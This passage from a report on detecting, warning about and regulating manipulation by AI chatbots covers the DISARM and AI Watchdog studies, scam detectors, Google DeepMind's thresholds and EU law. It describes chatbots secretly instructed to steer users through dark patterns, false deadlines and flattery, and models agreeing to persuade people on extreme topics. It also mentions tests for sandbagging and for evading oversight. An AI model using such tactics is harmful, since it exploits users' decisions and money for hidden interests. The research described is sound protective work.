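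Rates don't transfer easily between products either. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and replies resemble Claude's, and they say that rates probably vary a great deal between companies. Their figures also describe Claude models from 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

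### Privacy and dependence on companies

Anthropic's software had to process about 1.5 million conversations to find 1,140 severe cases. Some of the conversations mentioned abuse or suicidal thoughts, and many contained private information about people who had never used Claude. When Claude's replies risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt.

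Anthropic limits this intrusion with Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and summarizes them with paraphrased quotes, so that nobody has to read the originals. Anthropic says a newer system, Anthropic Insights, also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. These protections make the results harder to check. Sharma and colleagues validated their detector on conversations that users had submitted as feedback, not on the main sample, and they found that Clio's summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. Privacy rules also kept them from linking one person's conversations, which is one reason they couldn't study lasting harm.

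Detectors that run on users' own devices could avoid central scanning if they reported only totals. Donated chat logs come with the user's consent, but not that of the other people mentioned in them. Volunteers are also rarely typical users.

The other problem is that the company usually holds the data, chooses the sample and decides what to publish. In Anthropic's study, Claude models also rated conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could run the same test. Anthropic has gone further in a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that each group could study its own questions using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. But the groups see only aggregate results and still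 rely on Anthropic to draw the sample and run the analysis.

An auditor can use test accounts without access to private messages or a company's permission. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 crawl that found dark patterns on 11% of about 11,000 shopping websites, and note that more than 10,000 websites now use third-party chatbot plugins. An auditor could pose as customers and send those chatbots scripted messages, much as the companion-app researchers sent scripted goodbyes. The measured rate of manipulation would depend on the script, so the auditor would need to base the script on what real customers ask.

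## Warning users during a conversation

A warning has to reach a customer before she decides whether to accept the voucher, whereas an audit may find the manipulation months later. A warning system checks the chatbot's reply and, if it flags manipulation, shows the user what it found. She can then carry on, push back or leave. In 2026, researchers tested two such systems, DISARM and AI Watchdog, with people talking to manipulative chatbots.

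### How DISARM works

After the chatbot's first three replies, DISARM (Disclosing Incentives and Strategies to Aid Resistance to Manipulation) displays a notice in the middle of the screen. The notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the type of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). DISARM also adds small tags under any earlier replies that contained a manipulative tactic. After a short tutorial, the user can ignore the notice and tags and keep chatting.

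If the user clicks a tagged reply, DISARM highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic and explains in a sentence how it may be influencing her. It also names the hidden incentive the tactic may serve. For the airline's reply, it might highlight "Considering how tight things are right now" and add that the airline may want customers to take vouchers. A summary styled like a nutrition label gives the share of replies that used a tactic and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. The summary stays collapsed in a corner until she opens it or the conversation ends.

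The prototype in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and incentive so far. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming, so the researchers removed it. They also delayed the opening notice, because it sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply.

The tags were probably far more accurate than an independent detector's would be, because they came from the chatbot's own plan, which had at most one tactic and one incentive per reply.

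### What DISARM changed

The researchers recruited 500 American adults online and analysed responses from 488, of whom 238 used DISARM and 250 talked to the same chatbot without it. Participants rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100, then picked a topic on which they had a weak opinion and exchanged seven to ten messages with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money.

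People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards that belief, and people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Individual changes varied widely. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with DISARM would have moved less than a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time.

| Rating after the conversation (1 to 7) | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
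|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| The advice was biased | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The researchers then told everyone about the chatbot's hidden incentive and asked them to rate the advice again. Even after learning this, people without DISARM rated the advice more favourably on all five questions than people with DISARM had before they were told. The gaps were small and the researchers didn't test them, but they suggest that warning people during the conversation lowers their opinion of the advice more than telling them about the incentive afterwards.

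The study has important gaps. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulative may not want to admit that it changed their minds. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we don't know whether DISARM would also make people reject honest advice. There was some sign of wider distrust, because belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests at heart fell by 0.4 points with DISARM and hardly at all without it. The comparison group got no warning, so the opening notice alone might have produced much of the effect.

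The researchers also sorted all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group by how people responded to the chatbot. About 41% contained no pushback, 28% argued with the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. The 41% figure probably understates how much people resisted the chatbot after the warning, because it includes the three messages they sent before the warning appeared, which may make up as much as 37% of the total. People who pushed back less moved further towards the harmful belief, but they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

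### AI Watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a separate monitor that reads the conversation and doesn't need the chatbot's plan. An animated dog beside the chat sleeps when nothing is happening, watches during the conversation and barks when a classifier finds one of five dark patterns from DarkBench. When the dog barks, the user sees the name of the suspected pattern and a question that prompts them to reconsider the exchange. The classifier is Llama 3.3 70B, which is given a short definition of each pattern. Some definitions include sample phrases, such as "You're so insightful!" for flattery.

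The 150 participants, 30 in each of five groups, used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. GPT-4o had hidden instructions to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies. After each of these, participants chose between two options or decided whether to accept a suggestion. They could also flag any message that seemed to contain a dark pattern.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Dark patterns flagged |
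|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The live warning that people could dismiss was the only intervention that significantly reduced how often they followed the AI's steering. In the clearest example, GPT-4o praised the more expensive, lower-rated of two Paris hotels. Half of the group with no intervention chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning.

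Most of the other choices are harder to interpret. In the flattery test, for example, GPT-4o complimented the participant and then made a suggestion that might have been good, so declining it wasn't necessarily a better decision. The participants also made choices after ordinary replies, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the warnings made them more reluctant after those replies too.

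### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

The airline's customer might notice that the assistant is playing on her money worries, understand why its argument is bad, trust it less, or take the refund. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, she could take the refund only because an interruption made her check the prices, or she could recognize the manipulation and still take the voucher because she is tired of arguing.

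Three larger experiments show that warnings can affect these outcomes differently. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with a chatbot that secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Another group got a warning about promotion and saw "Sponsored" labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a campaign's chatbot. Some saw an "AI-generated" label, and others saw the label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions. Before a political conversation, some of the 3,208 American participants in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, saw a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade people and may present only one side.

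| Warning | Noticing | Trust | Beliefs or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Score for spotting promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | | 55.5% chose a promoted book instead of 61.2% (not significant) |
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No meaningful change | No meaningful change in warmth towards the chatbot | Moved 13.1 points instead of 12.6 |
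| Label, aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | People rated the conversation as more manipulative | About 5 points colder towards the chatbot, out of 100 | Moved 6.3 points instead of 12.6 |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | | No significant drop in trust in generative AI | Moved about 46% less |

None of these columns covers understanding, which is harder to measure. The DISARM researchers asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve, which is a reasonable test of it, but they don't report the answers.

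The bookshop experiment shows most clearly that people can recognise steering and still follow it. The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but had no significant effect on what people chose. The labels may still have helped, because the rough 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to an increase of one. Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable, since it promoted books at random and they were no worse than the others. Most people who had turned down a $1 bonus to keep their book still kept it after learning which books the chatbot had promoted.

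Other studies found similar results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranking stocks recognised that an AI was personalising its advice and said it had influenced them, but their rankings still changed. In the AI Watchdog study, people flagged human-like talk more often than any other dark pattern, yet they followed 73% of the suggestions that came with it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the reverse can also happen, since their dismissable warning changed people's choices without increasing flagging or ratings of how present dark patterns were. The flagging result is weak evidence for this, because people had little reason to flag a message that the dog had already barked at, and a study with 30 people per group could easily have missed a moderate change.

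Warnings reduced influence in several of these experiments, and they seem to work best when they tell people something new. The "AI-generated" label probably failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. But they didn't know the chatbot's instructions. Similarly, when the chatbot in DISARM's prototype was so blatant that people recognised the manipulation themselves, they were less interested in opening the explanations.

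### Timing, friction and detail

A general warning can appear before the conversation starts and needs no detector. Orchinik and Rand's results, which haven't yet been peer reviewed, are a good reason to try this first. The effect was modest in absolute terms, at about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved people far to begin with. A warning about a specific reply has to wait until the software has a reply to read. It may be more useful in a long conversation, where the user could have forgotten a general warning by the time the sales pitch arrives. The AI Watchdog study doesn't show which is better, because the live warnings and the briefings didn't differ significantly.

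A system could also check each reply before showing it. This would keep the user from reading manipulative messages, but it would slow the chat and give the software power to censor. If a chatbot writes a plan before it replies, as DISARM's did, its operator could stop the manipulative reply. DISARM proposes work on this, and argues that a chatbot should change its behaviour when a user asks it to stop, instead of leaving her to keep defending herself.

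Warnings that people had to respond to, and couldn't just dismiss, didn't significantly reduce compliance, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected them to work best. They suggest that writing a reply may use up attention people need for judging the advice, but they didn't measure attention. DISARM's compromise of one compulsory notice followed by optional details is sensible, though nobody in the study used a version without the compulsory notice.

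More detailed warnings don't always work better. In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some people were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, and this worked no better than the general warning alone. A short alert with an explanation one click away therefore seems a better default than a full analysis of every reply. Users still need the explanation because they can't check whether an accusation is fair if they see only the label "emotional pressure".

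### False alarms and missed tactics

The published error counts imply that AI Watchdog warned users about 13 of the 28 replies in the dismissable group, and that roughly a third of those warnings were for replies with no planned dark pattern. Some of those replies may have contained one by accident, but most of the warnings about them were probably false alarms, since human coders found dark patterns in only about 2% of the supposedly neutral replies they checked.

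Frequent warnings lose their effect as people get used to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security warnings showing that varying a warning's appearance slows this process but doesn't prevent it. DISARM and AI Watchdog were each tested in a single session, so their results provide little evidence of whether warnings still work after users have seen many of them.

False alarms also do harm when people believe them. A user might reject good medical advice because the chatbot's sympathy triggered a warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty fact-checking device steered people away from accurate information. General warnings carry a similar risk. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether theirs would also weaken persuasion that helps people, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

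Users can also rely on the tool too much by treating a reply without a tag as safe. This was unlikely to mislead DISARM's participants because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, but a real detector would miss some tactics. DISARM also warns of a "protective honeypot", an interface that reassures people enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. Its participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study couldn't show whether the warnings would have made them leave sooner.

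### Who controls the warnings

As tested, DISARM needs the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, and a business that is secretly manipulating customers is unlikely to publish its plan. An independent monitor avoids that problem but has to read every message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They want monitors to run on the user's device, although their prototype sent each exchange to a classifier they hosted.

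The monitor itself can influence people. If a dismissable bark can change a hotel choice without making people noticeably more aware of manipulation, a company could use the same bark to steer them away from a competitor. A monitor could also collect information about who is easiest to steer. Participants who trusted AI more tended to follow the chatbot's suggestions more often and report less manipulation, so a record of their conversations would be useful to a manipulator. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore call for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

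### Scammers and manipulative partners

A human manipulator has no system prompt to disclose, and a scam may take months. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary, so it can connect a request for money with weeks of earlier flattery. It first assesses the conversation after three messages, then every five messages if it finds no threat or every two if the threat is high. It also gives short advice in the user's language.

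The detector caught all 83 scams in a collection of romance frauds and was 97.8% accurate on a new set of conversations covering eight types of scam. In two user studies, with 100 and 45 people, participants reported more trust in AI scam detection and more confidence in themselves after trying the system. The studies had no comparison group, and greater trust could be a problem if the detector misses a scam. The system can run without sending conversations to an outside company, but its main language model has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a phone.

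*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) had a comparison group, and AI assistance made people better at recognising scams. Participants under 25 were worse than older people at spotting fake job offers and rated the assistance as less helpful, but they did better with it than without it. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore drop a tool for the people who most need it.

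A detector that raises many false alarms could make users so cautious that they miss important messages. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom had younger relatives who advised them to avoid unknown callers. This helped protect them from scams, but they also missed important calls, including urgent medical notifications.

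We can learn little from chatbot users about how warnings would work for someone with a manipulative partner. The partner may have access to her phone, so a visible alert could put her in danger. A false alarm could damage a good relationship, and if no alert appears in a bad one, she might doubt her own judgement. She also can't leave a relationship as easily as a chatbot user can close a chat. A safer design might let her choose which messages to check, keep no visible record, and describe the wording without judging her partner. It would need testing with people who have lived through such relationships, and with the organisations that support them, before anyone offered it as protection.

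## Using the results in release decisions and in law

A company can use the results of a manipulation test to help decide whether to release a model, and a regulator can use them as evidence against a business. A count of manipulative tactics is rarely enough for either purpose, because the main thresholds in company policy and EU law depend on how much harm the manipulation could do.

### The level at which Google DeepMind would act

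Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its rules on severe AI risks in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

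Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with an alert threshold. The alert threshold is lower than the critical level, so that a model should trigger it before a later version reaches the level unnoticed. In simplified form,

$$A = C - g,$$

where $C$ is the score at the critical level, $g$ is the most that models might improve before the next test and $A$ is the alert threshold. If the critical score were 60 and models might gain 15 points between tests, the alert would go off at 45. These numbers are invented, and the real threshold may also draw on expert judgement.

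A model below the threshold can proceed to release. If a model reaches the threshold, experts look more closely at how near it is to the critical level. They may recommend safeguards, or move the threshold if they think the model is still far from that level. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and internal approval before public release.

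When judging that risk, Google DeepMind can consider whether rival models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning makes sense for one release, but if every company used it, the least careful company's safeguards would become the standard for all of them.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover weapons and loss of human control, but not manipulation. An airline assistant that persuaded customers to give up $270 would therefore be far below anything the framework is designed to catch.

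### What Google measured in Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study that was earlier and smaller than the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Of its 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. The difference between the two models wasn't significant, and the results were far below the alert threshold.

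Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. This had little effect on the release decision, because Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the critical level. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached that level, approved the release, and promised to monitor the tactics and look into further safeguards.

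The study found "no significant uplift" over the older model, but Gemini 3 Pro could still have been moderately more persuasive. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models and about half of them changed their minds, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 10 percentage points. It is harder to judge how far the results fell below the alert threshold, because the report gives no figure for the threshold.

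Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. By contrast, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model complied with almost any request to persuade someone, including on topics such as radicalisation, without a jailbreak (a trick to get round a model's safeguards). The two tests used different prompts, and neither measured whether anyone was persuaded. But a release decision that depends on efficacy can allow the release of a model that will attempt almost any persuasion.

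Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, including threat models, an assessment against the critical level and independent testing. According to the report's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google can't rule out that without safeguards the model approaches three capability levels, which concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight. Manipulation isn't among them, so Google presumably considers the model further from the critical level for manipulation.

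### Why OpenAI and Anthropic don't treat persuasion the same way

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. It dropped the category in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be severe and either immediate or irreversible. It moved persuasion to its usage policies, misuse investigations and Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts.

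Anthropic has kept persuasion out of the capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Anthropic deals with manipulation mainly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and a business that deploys Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency.

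These rules cover everyday manipulation that Google DeepMind's critical level would miss, but they are instructions to a model and don't show that it follows them. There is some outside evidence of how models behave. In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion on conspiracy theories almost every time. In their February 2026 update, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no manipulation threshold, did better on this test than Google DeepMind, which had just introduced one. A general safety grade wouldn't show this difference. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its broad set of evaluations, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

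xAI, like Google, treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation among the four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. It describes the risk as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore assess manipulation under the code even if their own frameworks set no threshold for it. Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for such models apply whether or not a company signs.

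### The elements of Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation. Under paragraph 1(a), an AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Under paragraph 1(b), a system may not distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

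| Element | What a detector could supply | What else an authority would need |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, 1(a) | Flagged passages and how often they occur | Facts showing that a claim was false; the system prompt |
| Exploited vulnerability, 1(b) | A higher rate of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to matched ones | Proof that the vulnerability has one of the listed causes |
| Material distortion of behaviour | A consistent push towards one option, which suggests an objective | Sales targets, or an experiment showing an effect |
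| Impaired decision, 1(a) | Passages that misstate or conceal something relevant | Evidence of what people understood and would otherwise have chosen |
| Significant harm | Almost nothing | Financial losses, medical evidence, complaints |

The law applies whether distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so an authority that finds the objective stated in the system prompt may not need an experiment to show the effect. The company also does not have to intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data without anyone intending it. Testing is more important for these systems because there may be no incriminating instruction to find.

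The guidelines, which don't bind courts, interpret some vulnerabilities narrowly. Being heavily in debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness doesn't count as a social one, because anyone can experience it. A companion app that exploits a lonely user would therefore usually have to fall under paragraph 1(a) to be banned. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. In one example, the ban doesn't apply to a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm.

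Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the fines in August 2025, but there seem to be no published decisions on a manipulative chatbot. Regulators have used other laws. For example, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 for breaches of privacy law.

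### A subscription chatbot with a false deadline

Suppose a customer asks a meal-planning app's chatbot to cancel her subscription. The chatbot offers her a year at half price and says the offer expires in ten minutes. In fact, everyone who tries to cancel gets the same offer, on any day.

The false deadline is a deceptive technique. A detector could flag the urgent wording, but it would flag a real deadline too. An investigator could establish that the deadline is false by trying to cancel again the next day.

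To test for distortion, the company or a court-appointed expert could randomly show some customers the offer with the deadline and others the same offer without it. If 40% of the first group accepted and 30% of the second, the deadline persuaded about ten customers in every 100. This would be good evidence that the deadline changed decisions, although it wouldn't identify whose. The deadline also plausibly impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision, since it gave them a false reason not to compare prices.

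The case would probably fail on harm. Each of those customers paid €72 for a year of meal plans, which is hardly a significant loss. If 50,000 customers saw the deadline, 5,000 of them would have paid a total of €360,000. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, and scale is a factor in the guidelines, so a regulator could argue that the losses should be counted together. It remains unclear whether many small losses can amount to one significant harm.

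The answer could change if the customer had told the chatbot that she was heavily in debt, and it had used this to sell her a €3,000 coaching course on credit. Both the vulnerability and the harm would then be much easier to establish under paragraph 1(b).

The meal-planning company would still be in trouble under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One is falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to rush people into a decision. A consumer authority wouldn't have to show that the deadline changed anyone's mind or caused significant harm. The transcript and the second cancellation attempt would provide most of the evidence it needed.

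### Deceptive interfaces and human-like chatbots

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm, but it applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and not to practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. The meal-planning chatbot would fall outside it on both grounds. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the rule, though the case concerned a badge and not conversation.

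China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, in force since July 2026, deal with conversation more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from harming users through emotional manipulation and from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to let users leave easily and without obstruction, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A detector could help enforce the rule about leaving, because a regulator could repeat the companion-app researchers' test with scripted goodbyes. The rule about unreasonable decisions would be much harder to test, since someone would have to decide what a reasonable user would have done.

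### Where to set the harm threshold

Critics of a significant-harm threshold can point out that most manipulation causes small harms. A companion app that delays a goodbye takes a few minutes of the user's time, and the airline's voucher costs the customer $270. Neither loss is likely to meet the threshold, even if the same software causes it for millions of people. Detectors also supply less evidence of harm than of any other element, so investigators may never pursue cases in which the technique is obvious.

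Removing the threshold would create a different problem, because advertising often appeals to emotion and is meant to produce decisions people wouldn't otherwise have made. The AI Act's preamble states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. But that distinction would be difficult to apply with the available tools, since the ChatbotManip annotators often saw manipulation where the chatbot was told only to be persuasive. With labels this uncertain, a cautious company facing fines of up to 7% of turnover for any manipulative technique might stop its chatbot from recommending anything.

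The critics are right about Article 5 but sometimes overlook consumer law, which already covers a good deal of smaller-scale commercial manipulation. The harder cases are those in which nobody is selling anything, such as a chatbot that promotes a political view, or in which the tactic isn't on the directive's blacklist. A guilt trip at the end of a conversation may be unfair under the directive's general rules, but an authority would have to show that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decisions.

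Adding specific chatbot practices to the blacklist would be better than lowering the threshold for everything. The list could include refusing to acknowledge a request to leave, or using someone's stated money problems to sell them a worse product. Detectors are more reliable on narrow questions like these, and businesses would know what to avoid. Companies can invent tactics that aren't on the list, so the general ban would still be necessary for serious cases.

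### What outsiders need to check a claim of low risk

Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that a reader should be able to trace a company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. For manipulation, developers would have to publish at least the following:

- The alert threshold as a number, fixed before the test. "Below the threshold" means little if nobody outside the company knows what the threshold is.
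- The number of participants in each group, the size of each effect and its margin of error. With half of people changing their minds, about 770 people per model would be needed to bring the margin on a comparison down to 5 percentage points.
- The system prompts, including a condition with no persuasive goal and one that resembles an ordinary business's instructions.
- The judge's rubric, with its error rates on borderline replies and on replies to vulnerable users.
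- Which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test.
- Results for the same measures across successive models. thezvi complains that the Gemini 4 report switches between older models for its comparisons so that the new one always looks better.

The Gemini 3 Pro report meets some of these conditions. It gives the number of participants, the type of baseline and the measures of belief and behaviour, and it describes automated checks for deliberate underperformance. But it doesn't include the threshold or the full instructions to the chatbot. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework more broadly for still depending on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an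 unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but the company itself decides whether this has happened.

The Code of Practice only partly fills this gap. Signatories must send a full model report to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove commercially sensitive details.

A scammer could use a tested set of manipulative instructions, and a developer could train a model to pass any public scenario. These risks justify keeping some test scenarios private, but not the threshold, the sample sizes or the judge's error rates. Independent researchers could run the private scenarios themselves and publish the results without the company's approval. They would also need access to the model as customers receive it, with a business's system prompt in place.
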